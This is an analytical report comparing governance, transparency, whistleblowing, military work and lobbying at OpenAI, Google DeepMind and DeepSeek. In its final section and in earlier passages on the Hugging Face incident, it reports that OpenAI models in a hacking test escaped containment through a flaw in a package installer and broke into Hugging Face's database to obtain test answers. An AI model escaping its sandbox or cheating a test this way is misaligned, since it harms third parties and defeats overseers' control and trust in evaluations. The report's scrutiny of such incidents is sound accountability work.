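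Technical standards rank below these rules. One of them, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the security assessment. It is officially a recommendation, but companies follow it in practice because regulators use it to judge compliance with the binding rules. Drafts and policy speeches have no legal force, though companies often adjust to them early. A search limited to American-style voluntary pledges would miss most of what shapes DeepSeek's conduct.

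According to the same summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or sets out how to assess them. DeepSeek can therefore comply with Chinese law without writing anything like OpenAI's safety framework.

The public can see some of the results. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's app can check whether it labels its output. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, publishes lists of generative AI services that have completed their filing, but it does not publish their security assessments. It is still worth looking for public reports to regulators, as Wan and colleagues did.

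| Rules | OpenAI and Google | DeepSeek | Open to the public | Seen only by authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered if it supplies the EU market | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, replies to requests |
| EU general-purpose code | Signed | Not signed | List of signatories | Most evidence of compliance |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Covered | Unclear, depends partly on revenue | Safety framework | Incident reports |
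| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Covered | Unclear, depends partly on revenue | Safety framework | Incident reports |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Only for services offered to the public in China | Covered | Labels on output, lists of registered services | Security assessments |

### Reading silence

If a search for DeepSeek's whistleblower policy finds nothing, the company may have no policy, may have one that only employees can read, may have described one to a regulator, or may have posted one on a Chinese page that the searcher never opened. A table would show the same blank in all four cases, although the first is a failing of the company and the last is the result of an incomplete search.

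Companies have practices they haven't published, so searching only for a specific policy can miss relevant evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind had no public whistleblower policy by June 2026. But the institute names it among the companies that either gave details in its survey or had published something close, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

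The Hugging Face hack shows how hard it can be to know what a government has received. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. However, Euractiv's August article links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notice arrived after the blog post. Without the notice and its date, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI notified the EU late, or promptly but privately.

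The absence of a public document is stronger evidence when a law requires the company to publish one. If a careful search doesn't turn up an EU training summary, the company probably either hasn't complied or believes it is exempt, since a private copy would not satisfy the duty to publish. The absence of a public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek is much weaker evidence, because none of the laws in the table clearly requires the company to publish one.

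The AI Safety Index's reviewers disagreed over this kind of silence at DeepSeek, which had no public whistleblowing channel but also no reported case of retaliation. Some found little to evaluate, and others noted the clean record. The institute itself commented that such a record neither demonstrates accountability nor documents a failure. DeepSeek's average grade for governance was an F, though that grade also covers the company's structure and the quality of its policies.

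The less likely a problem is to be reported, the less an absence of reports should reassure anyone. If a reader starts with a 30 percent chance that an AI company has punished somebody for raising safety concerns, and journalists would uncover such a case 60 percent of the time, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 15 percent. If they would uncover it only 10 percent of the time, hearing nothing lowers it only to about 28 percent. These numbers are invented, but the second case is probably closer to DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou with no public channel for complaints. Reporters in San Francisco cover OpenAI's staff disputes closely, and the institute's reviewers could cite a named employee whom OpenAI allegedly fired. I would say only that the reviewers who found little to evaluate read DeepSeek's record better than the others did.

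### Unequal chances to supply evidence

OpenAI and Google wrote their own reports for the transparency index, but DeepSeek did not. A company that writes its own report can ask its internal teams for answers and decide to release new information. In the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators on average. Researchers compiled DeepSeek's 2025 report, partly from Chinese sources, so it initially contained no such new disclosures.

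Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not DeepSeek. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing, on which there is especially little information in public documents, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind could provide details that remained missing for DeepSeek.

Z.ai, a developer in Beijing, replied to the survey, so being a Chinese company doesn't explain why DeepSeek didn't. Replying also didn't guarantee a better grade, since Z.ai got an F for governance while Alibaba Cloud, which did not reply, got a D-. The survey probably helped companies more if they already had practices to describe.

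A fair table should show whether each answer was published by the company unprompted, given to a researcher who asked, or pieced together from scattered pages. It also helps to run the same searches for all three companies, in English and Chinese, and to list the places where nothing was found.

### An AI agent as a second searcher

Wan and colleagues built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search for material on DeepSeek and five other companies. They also used it to test whether a model that carries out a series of searches by itself could do part of this work. For each indicator, they compared the agent's findings with the human team's and recorded which had found more.

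People found information that the agent missed on 4 to 16 indicators per company, with an average of 8. The agent found information that people missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company, with an average of 13. The agent missed fewer indicators than the human team for five of the six companies, and the two tied on Alibaba, where each missed 16.

The human researchers and the agent were good at different things. For indicators about data, computing and the other ingredients of a model, the agent found extra material on at most one per company and missed as many as eight. The researchers think this is because such facts tend to be deep in a few technical documents. For indicators about use after release, where facts are scattered over many pages, the agent added material on 3 to 14 per company. For DeepSeek, it would make sense to have a person read the technical reports closely and an agent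 search the policies, help pages and terms of use.

The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, while the human team's errors were mostly omissions. Experts had to check the agent's findings, and they often needed detailed knowledge of the subject to decide whether a passage answered an indicator. Claude 4 dates from 2025, and current models would probably miss less. But if nobody checks the source, an irrelevant passage recorded as evidence can distort a comparison more than a missed document.

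A skilled team searching for weeks without the agent missed relevant material on about 13% of indicators, and both the team and the agent may have missed more. Some of what the agent found only added to material the team already had, so the share of indicators wrongly left blank was probably lower. Still, one search by one person in one language is not enough to justify entering "nothing found" for DeepSeek, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

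## Governance: who controls each company and who can stop a release

A company's structure matters most when the people who want to sell a model disagree with the people who worry about it. Suppose a competitor has just released a new model, and two days before a company launches its own, the safety team reports that the safeguards fail too often against people planning cyberattacks and asks for a month's delay. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, different people would decide whether to delay the launch, and outsiders know far more about some of these decision-makers than others.

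### OpenAI's foundation and its special shares

OpenAI's business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 percent of it. The Foundation also holds a separate class of stock, Class N, which lets its board choose the company's directors, a power that a 26 percent stake would not normally give. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent and still control the company's board.

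These terms come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The attorney general supervises charities and could have challenged the October 2025 restructuring, but he agreed not to object in return for the promises in the memorandum. Only the Foundation's board may appoint the company's directors. It may also remove them, but the memorandum applies the word "sole" only to appointments, so others may have some power of removal too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets. The Foundation can give up its Class N stock if its board chooses, but it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. This clause doesn't require his permission, but the notice would give the state time to go to court.

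So a lot depends on the Foundation's directors. Nine of the eleven also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that the Foundation have at least two directors who are not on the company's board within a year, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

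Some directors also have outside financial interests. *OpenAI Report Card* cites court filings showing that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring. These interests make the two boards a weaker check on each other, though this evidence doesn't show that any director has put them first.

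### An objection at OpenAI

The safety team would take its evidence to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, this group only makes a recommendation. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether to grant the month's delay or launch on schedule.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised this power to override the group, but it isn't obvious that the group should have the last word. Its members are employees, so they might find it hard to resist the people who run the company, and it helps to have one identifiable person to blame for a bad launch. The override is much less worrying if someone independent of Altman learns of the disagreement and can reverse his decision.

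OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, receives information about release decisions and can reverse them. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, it can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security matters, members of the committee and the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' returns. In theory, a rival's launch would therefore be no reason to hurry, though a director could argue that falling behind a less careful competitor would itself harm the mission.

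Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security". The outcome of a dispute could therefore depend on whether the launch counts as a safety matter. The contract that gives the committee its approval right isn't public either, although OpenAI has to give California a copy.

The advisory group's role may also be less secure than it looks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain reports that this framework omits the advisory group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, but a launch that bypassed the advisory group might breach only OpenAI's earlier, voluntary document.

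The public might never learn that the advisers had objected. OpenAI promises to publish summaries of its tests and the reasoning behind its release decisions for its more dangerous models, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. The Future of Life Institute's account of the framework mentions no duty to disclose the advisers' disagreement. Employees can see summaries of the advisers' recommendations, within confidentiality limits, so they would be the most likely to notice an override.

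### How OpenAI's committee has used its power

When California and Delaware approved OpenAI's restructuring, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

Kolter testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee also delayed other releases by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter testified that there had been no pushback. His testimony is the best public evidence that anyone outside management has delayed a release at any of the three companies.

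This evidence is still limited. In the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't name the models or say why they were delayed or for how long. The committee received its authority in September 2024, so both delays could predate the restructuring. We also don't know what would happen if Altman refused such a request. The public learned about the delays only because Musk sued.

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, on 27 June the company's responders had linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a set of cybersecurity tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

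All of these decisions came before any release, so the power to halt releases would not have helped. The committee also has authority over model development, but outsiders don't know whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. California's attorney general is also investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

The committee may lack the staff to keep up. Its members are part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation worked full-time on overseeing the company. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to reasonable help from the company's personnel without charge, but the agreement that sets out this help is private. Although the Foundation's committee can stop a launch, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation at the Musk trial as a "grantmaking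 organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

Not For Private Gain is not neutral, and its criticisms overlap with the AI Safety Index's. Two of the five people who wrote its update work for Encode, an advocacy group whose founder is one of the index's seven reviewers. However, other people can check the court transcript and OpenAI's incident report.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

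Alphabet ultimately owns Google DeepMind, which has no foundation above it and no share class reserved for a safety mission. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Alphabet shares that carry ten votes each. According to Alphabet's annual proxy statements, the two have for years held just over half of all votes, so the other shareholders combined could not outvote them.

Alphabet's directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They can still withhold a dangerous model, since courts usually give directors wide discretion to judge what is good for a company in the long run. But no agreement like OpenAI's memorandum with California requires them to set profit aside when a safety team objects.

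It is much harder to find out who would hear the objection. Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind can release a model once "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The Future of Life Institute could not find a named decision-maker. Version 2.0 gave three examples of bodies that might approve a plan for dealing with a risk: the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify which of them would make the final decision.

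The institute found no executive specifically responsible for risk, no named board committee and no audit function in the framework. It concluded that "it remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". This criticism concerns what Google publishes, so someone may still be able to stop a launch. One of the councils might have a firm veto, which would make it more powerful than OpenAI's advisory group, or all three might only give advice that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's new head, is free to ignore. Google has not said which is the case.

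In the imagined case, the objection would go through legal, compliance and safety reviews, and someone Google hasn't named would decide. Google's senior management and Alphabet's board could presumably overrule that person. Google may tell a government if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't mitigated. The institute's summary mentions no promise to tell the public that a safety team had objected.

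The institute sent its survey in April and the reviewers began grading in June, so the survey answers printed with the index are not replies to these criticisms. OpenAI announced in August that it would update its framework, but it was responding to the Hugging Face attack and to signs that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. On 19 November, Stokel-Walker still described Altman or his designate as making the final decision.

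### DeepSeek and its founder

DeepSeek appears to have the simplest chain of authority. Until June 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, relied on profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, to fund it, so no outside investor could push for an early launch or question one.

Chinese registration records put the second round's investors at 17.3 percent. These records are good evidence of share ownership but weaker evidence of voting power. Chinese company law lets a company give some owners more votes than their shares would suggest, and the public register does not normally include the articles or investor agreements that set such terms. The new investors might therefore have a veto over major decisions, or almost no say. A Shanghai prospectus would have to explain these terms. For now, the claim that Liang remains in charge rests on his share of the money, his position as founder and an unnamed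 source.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 and 2026 entries on DeepSeek's structure both read only "For-profit company". DeepSeek has signed Chinese industry commitments, published in July 2025, that call for each company to designate a leader for AI safety and set up a specialist team. It may well have done so, but it has not published a framework that names the leader or explains what happens if that person objects.

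Judging by his ownership of the company, Liang would probably make the decision in the imagined case. No known body inside the company could overrule him, but Chinese regulators could suspend the service.

The timing of an objection also matters more at DeepSeek. OpenAI's committee could order the company to withdraw a faulty model from ChatGPT a week after launch. DeepSeek cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so a safety team there has to persuade the company before it uploads them. The same limit applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma. The public would probably never learn of such an objection at DeepSeek unless somebody leaked it.

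### What the whistleblower policies cover

An employee whose objection fails can still report the concern. California's SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Google DeepMind's London staff would rely mainly on British employment law. The Future of Life Institute reports that China has no regulatory framework to protect AI safety whistleblowers.

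The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It grouped the items under five headings and averaged the five results.

| Part of the policy | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Investigation of reports | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
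| Provisions specific to AI safety | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.0 |

Google scores slightly higher, even though only OpenAI has published a full policy, because the Future of Life Institute also counted companies' survey answers. An outsider can read OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and dispute the score, but for Google there is only a public code of conduct and its survey answers. The companies' positions have changed little since the 2025 edition, when the institute found a full public policy at OpenAI, fragments at Google and nothing at DeepSeek.

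OpenAI's policy, last updated in January 2026, covers breaches of the law and of its safety framework, credible safety concerns that break no particular rule, and pressure to suppress such concerns. Staff can report to a board member, the legal or personnel department, an outside party or a regulator. In the survey, OpenAI said it acknowledges reports within seven days and provides updates within 30 days. This is quick by corporate standards but too slow to stop a launch two days away, where the policy mostly makes a later investigation more likely.

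In the survey, OpenAI did not select former employees as people it protects from retaliation, or misleading statements about AI capabilities as something people can report. The second omission matters here because a company that overrules its safety team may then have to describe the model to regulators and customers. Google scored full marks on both points. OpenAI also stated that its confidentiality clauses can limit some public disclosures, but not reports made internally or to regulators.

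Neither company publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them, so almost everything outsiders know about how these policies work comes from disputes. Publishing such data is feasible, since Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens all release yearly figures on their internal reporting systems.

OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company cited an unrelated allegation of discrimination, and outsiders cannot tell how much her objection influenced the decision. OpenAI's agreements with former staff, which led to public disputes in 2024, are a clearer but older example of pressure on people who might speak out. The agreements stopped former staff from criticising the company and put their shares at risk.

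It seems unfair to read all three recent cases listed for Google DeepMind as evidence of how it treats safety concerns. In one, an AI engineer claims that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google denies. The others involve a sales employee and a former director in Google's cloud business, neither of whom was complaining about AI. A British judge has dismissed the sales employee's claims.

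DeepSeek's zeros mean only that the institute found no information, because it assigned a zero wherever it had nothing to assess.

### The evidence behind the grades

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave OpenAI a C for governance and accountability, Google DeepMind a C- and DeepSeek an F. No company scored above a B. On the institute's scale, a C means basic mechanisms with limited clarity or inconsistent use, and an F means governance is absent or nominal. The reviewers credited OpenAI and Google DeepMind for their reporting channels but thought the companies' treatment of staff did not match their policies.

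The gap between C and C- is too small to mean much. It also understates how different the two companies are, because the Foundation, the Class N stock and the committee that can halt a release all fall under only one of the domain's four indicators.

The institute collected its evidence about who approves a release under safety frameworks rather than in this domain, along with Altman's power to override his advisers and the lack of a decision-maker at Google DeepMind.

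DeepSeek's F fairly reflects what the company has published, but it is a poor guide to how the company treats its staff. Alibaba Cloud got a D- despite a documented case of retaliation. It seems to have earned some credit for publishing a code of ethics with a few relevant rules.

None of the three grades takes account of the Hugging Face attack, Christiano's appointment or the change of leadership at Google DeepMind.

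### Structure under commercial pressure

OpenAI's history gives good reason to doubt that legal power alone settles disputes over control. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its legal authority to fire Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement over safety, but the outcome may still discourage directors from blocking a valuable launch.

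In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, saying it needed to do this to raise more money. It dropped the proposal in May 2025 after outside resistance, including appeals to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Without that resistance, the Foundation might now be a charity that owns a large share of the business but doesn't control it.

That pressure is likely to grow. OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing (AsiaOne, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). After a listing, delaying a model would affect a share price that employees and investors watch every day. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contractual powers will remain in force after the listing.

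Comparing OpenAI with Google DeepMind gives little support to the case for formal structure. The two companies have very different owners, yet the Future of Life Institute found that both had weakened earlier pledges to pause. The two delays Kolter described suggest that OpenAI's committee makes some difference, but we know about them only because of a lawsuit. Google's councils may have held back several models without anyone outside the company knowing.

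Liang controls DeepSeek and doesn't need investors' money, so nobody can punish him for delaying a launch. That puts him in a better position than Altman to delay one, but he is also free to ignore any safety team. Both decisions depend on his own judgement, which can't be assessed from company records.

Three companies and so few visible decisions are not enough to show that governance structure predicts conduct. Knowing the structure still helps outsiders see whom to hold responsible. To predict conduct, I'd give more weight to occasions when somebody said no and kept their job. Kolter's two requests are the only good public examples here, and OpenAI could make them far more convincing by publishing the dates and reasons.

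### Answers to the governance questions

| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who legally controls the company? | **Specific.** The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors through its Class N stock. The signed agreement with California is public. | **Specific.** Alphabet owns it through Google, and Page and Brin have held most of Alphabet's votes through ten-vote shares. | **Partial.** Probably Liang Wenfeng. Registration records show shareholders, but the voting terms are missing. |
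| Who can stop a release? | **Specific.** Altman or his designate decides after hearing the Safety Advisory Group. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule him, and its chair has testified to two requests for delay. | **Partial.** An unnamed "governance function" must accept the risk. The final decision-maker and anyone who can overrule it are missing. | **Nothing found.** Liang probably decides, but DeepSeek has published no release procedure. |
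| Is there a whistleblower policy? | **Specific.** The full policy is public. Figures on its use are missing. | **Partial.** Google's code of conduct is public and the company described more in a survey. The full policy is missing. | **Nothing found.** A private policy may exist. |

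## Ethical commitments and company conduct

An employee who objects to a project has a stronger case if the company has already promised in writing not to do it. Some promises limit the company's own conduct, and others limit its customers'. A company could forbid its users to build weapons while supplying an army itself, so a reader needs to check both.

### What each company rules out

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that the principles included a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons and other technologies likely to cause overall harm. The list also ruled out surveillance that violates international norms. Google deleted the whole list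 on 4 February 2025. When asked why, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development.

The current version of Google's *AI Principles* does not ban any applications. Google says it will pursue projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", with "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence to align with international law and human rights. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025). That is harsh, but it is now much harder to show that Google has broken its principles. Under the old list of banned applications, a critic only had to show that Google was building a weapon, whereas now the critic has to show that it weighed the benefits and risks badly. Google publishes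 a yearly report on how it applies the principles, but it chooses what to include. It also has a list of prohibited uses for people who use its generative AI.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest, according to Euronews (2026). The second promise is hard to reconcile with the court filings on Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. The charter also included an unusual pledge to stop competing with another project, and help it, if that project shared OpenAI's values and came close to AGI first. Altman (2026) published new principles in *Our principles* on 26 April, and the commentary *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) notes that the pledge is missing from them. Omitting the pledge is not quite the same as withdrawing it, but nobody should now rely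 on it.

OpenAI's rules for customers are more concrete. Its *Usage policies* (2025) ban threats, the promotion of suicide, terrorism, and "weapons development, procurement, or use", among other things. The company can withhold access from anyone who breaks them.

DeepSeek's terms of use cover self-harm and hateful content, but it has published nothing like Google's principles or OpenAI's charter. Its 2023 model licence banned military use, but in January 2025 it released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open source licence that lists no banned uses. DeepSeek's staff rarely speak in public. One exception was the researcher Chen Deli, who warned at a state-backed conference that AI could shake society "to its core" by taking over human work, but did not commit DeepSeek to anything.

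### What the companies and their chatbots say about user protection

In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno of George Washington University tried to check such statements against one another. They studied Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI in December 2025 and January 2026. They first searched each company's website for policies on topics such as self-harm, personal data and accountability, then read technical documents for the same themes. Finally, they asked an older and a newer model from each company five questions, including what the model does when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm.

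Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI did not name anyone on their websites as responsible for their conduct towards users. The technical documents explained how the companies built their models but said little about protecting individual users. Google and OpenAI covered privacy and psychological harm in some detail, while DeepSeek's documents did not discuss user rights. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that Google and OpenAI do more to protect users than DeepSeek or xAI, but could not tell whether any of these protections work.

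The chatbots gave the most detailed answers, but they are also the weakest evidence. The answers on whether a company trains its models on users' data show why:

| Company | Website | Older model's answer | Newer model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, users can opt out | Yes, unless the user turns off a setting (Gemini 2.5) | Yes, in anonymised form (Gemini 3) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Only if the user opts in (GPT-4o) | Yes, unless the user opts out (GPT-5) |
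| DeepSeek | Yes, with no opt-out | No (R1) | Yes, users can opt out by email (V3.2) |

GPT-4o and R1 gave answers that their developers' websites contradict. A chatbot has no special access to its developer's practices. It produces likely text from its training data and sometimes from web searches, so it may repeat an old policy, a news story or a guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek V3.2 about self-harm, it described research on ChatGPT and a California law rather than any procedure of its own.

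Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that chatbots cannot give verified information about themselves. They reasonably argue that the answers still show what developers trained the models to say. But asking a model how it treats a suicidal user does not test how it responds to one. The researchers also viewed the websites only as they appear in the United States, so they could have missed Chinese pages on which DeepSeek discloses more. The study is therefore useful for comparing what the companies disclose, but its evidence does not fully support its ranking of how well they protect people.

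### Pledges in Seoul and in China

OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to identify dangerous capabilities that would count as red lines, decide what to do if a model reached them, and publish a safety framework. DeepSeek did not sign, but in December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a separate document, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments.

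Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found the Chinese text so similar to the Seoul commitments that it was probably modelled on them. Both include promises to test models for severe threats, be open about the models' abilities and limits, and set up teams responsible for safety. The Chinese text has more on securing data and infrastructure, and a line on safety measures for open source projects. Its main omission is Seoul's emphasis on red lines, so DeepSeek never promised the part of the Seoul commitments that outsiders can check most easily.

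Signing voluntary commitments may also be less of a free choice in China. A think tank under the country's industry ministry announced the commitments, and Singer notes that earlier pledges from the same industry alliance came before binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company may sign because it expects the promises to become law.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published the promised frameworks and are still implementing them. Both have since weakened their pledges to pause development, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a replacement. Z.ai signed in Seoul but has not published a framework, so signing alone is weak evidence of compliance. There is hardly any public evidence on whether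 DeepSeek has kept its Chinese commitments.

OpenAI and Google have also answered a long questionnaire on safety practices for the G7, a group of seven large democracies, which publishes the replies. DeepSeek has not, but this shouldn't count against it because China isn't in the G7. The same caution applies to the EU code that only OpenAI and Google have signed.

### Military use and the US allegations against DeepSeek

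OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024. That December it agreed to supply AI for anti-drone systems made by the defence company Anduril, and in June 2025 it signed a $200 million Pentagon contract. In February 2026 it agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. All of this is established, and OpenAI announced much of it itself.

OpenAI ruled out using its models in classified Pentagon work for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Critics found loopholes in the surveillance clause, so OpenAI added that its system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans at home. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for surveillance that happens as a by-product. The limit on weapons is also narrower than OpenAI's public usage policies. If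 an officer fired a missile at a target that an OpenAI model picked out, the public ban on weapons "use", as written, would seem to cover it, but the Pentagon limit might not, because a human fired the missile.

In a later statement, OpenAI repeated the three limits and said it supports laws on the riskiest military uses. Its principles for national security work acknowledge that giving powerful AI to any government risks concentrating power. OpenAI says technical safeguards and cloud-only deployment help enforce its limits, but outsiders can't inspect a classified network to check whether they do.

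Google has changed its position on military work more than once. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms barred the use of the laboratory's technology for military or surveillance work. Google let the Maven contract expire in 2019, then signed a cloud contract with the Israeli government and military in 2021 and won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme in 2022. These deals did not necessarily break the 2018 principles, which ruled out weapons rather than all military work. In April 2026 about 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, urged Google not to deepen its work with the Pentagon. Days later, news outlets reported a deal to use Gemini on classified networks.

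Google did not publicly seek firm guarantees from the Pentagon. It says it remains committed to a "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This is weaker than OpenAI's position because Google describes a shared view rather than a contractual limit.

In 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's AI, and the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese military hospitals were using its models. Neither case shows that DeepSeek helped, because anyone can download the weights. In mid-2025 a US official claimed that DeepSeek had given China's military and intelligence services support beyond its open models. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about the claim, which remains an allegation. As of June 2026, the US government had not put the company on any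 trade blacklist.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to build competitors. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice. DeepSeek has admitted that V3's training data contained OpenAI answers, but this doesn't establish whether it deliberately distilled OpenAI's models, because the answers could have been included by accident.

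### Lobbying on AI safety laws

In 2023, Sam Altman urged the US Senate to license AI developers and require outside audits. That year OpenAI also lobbied the EU to soften the AI Act, and in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, partly because the bill required outside evaluations and incident reports. In 2025, Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". In 2026, however, OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits.

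OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped to start Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $125 million to fight "burdensome regulation", including mandatory safety tests before release. OpenAI says that it does not directly fund any such group.

Google opposed SB 1047 too. Trade groups that include or represent Google have opposed California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, and groups with ties to it opposed New York's RAISE Act. A trade group's position is weaker evidence than Google's own, since the group's members may disagree. Even so, this opposition contrasts with the public warnings of Demis Hassabis, who said as head of Google DeepMind that the world must take AI risks as seriously as climate change.

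DeepSeek helped draft the Chinese national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI, which gave it influence over safety rules through a committee rather than a public campaign. Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so the company's silence on most policy questions may not be its own choice.

### Responding to serious incidents

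The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented incident at any of the three companies. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models responsible were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. Both were taking a hacking test, for which the company had reduced some of their usual refusals to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a program for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and then reached a machine that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and broke into its production database to get them.

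Many headlines called the models "rogue", but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, disagreed in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026): "It was asked to do something, and it did it." OpenAI admits that containment failed, which matters more than how the models are described.

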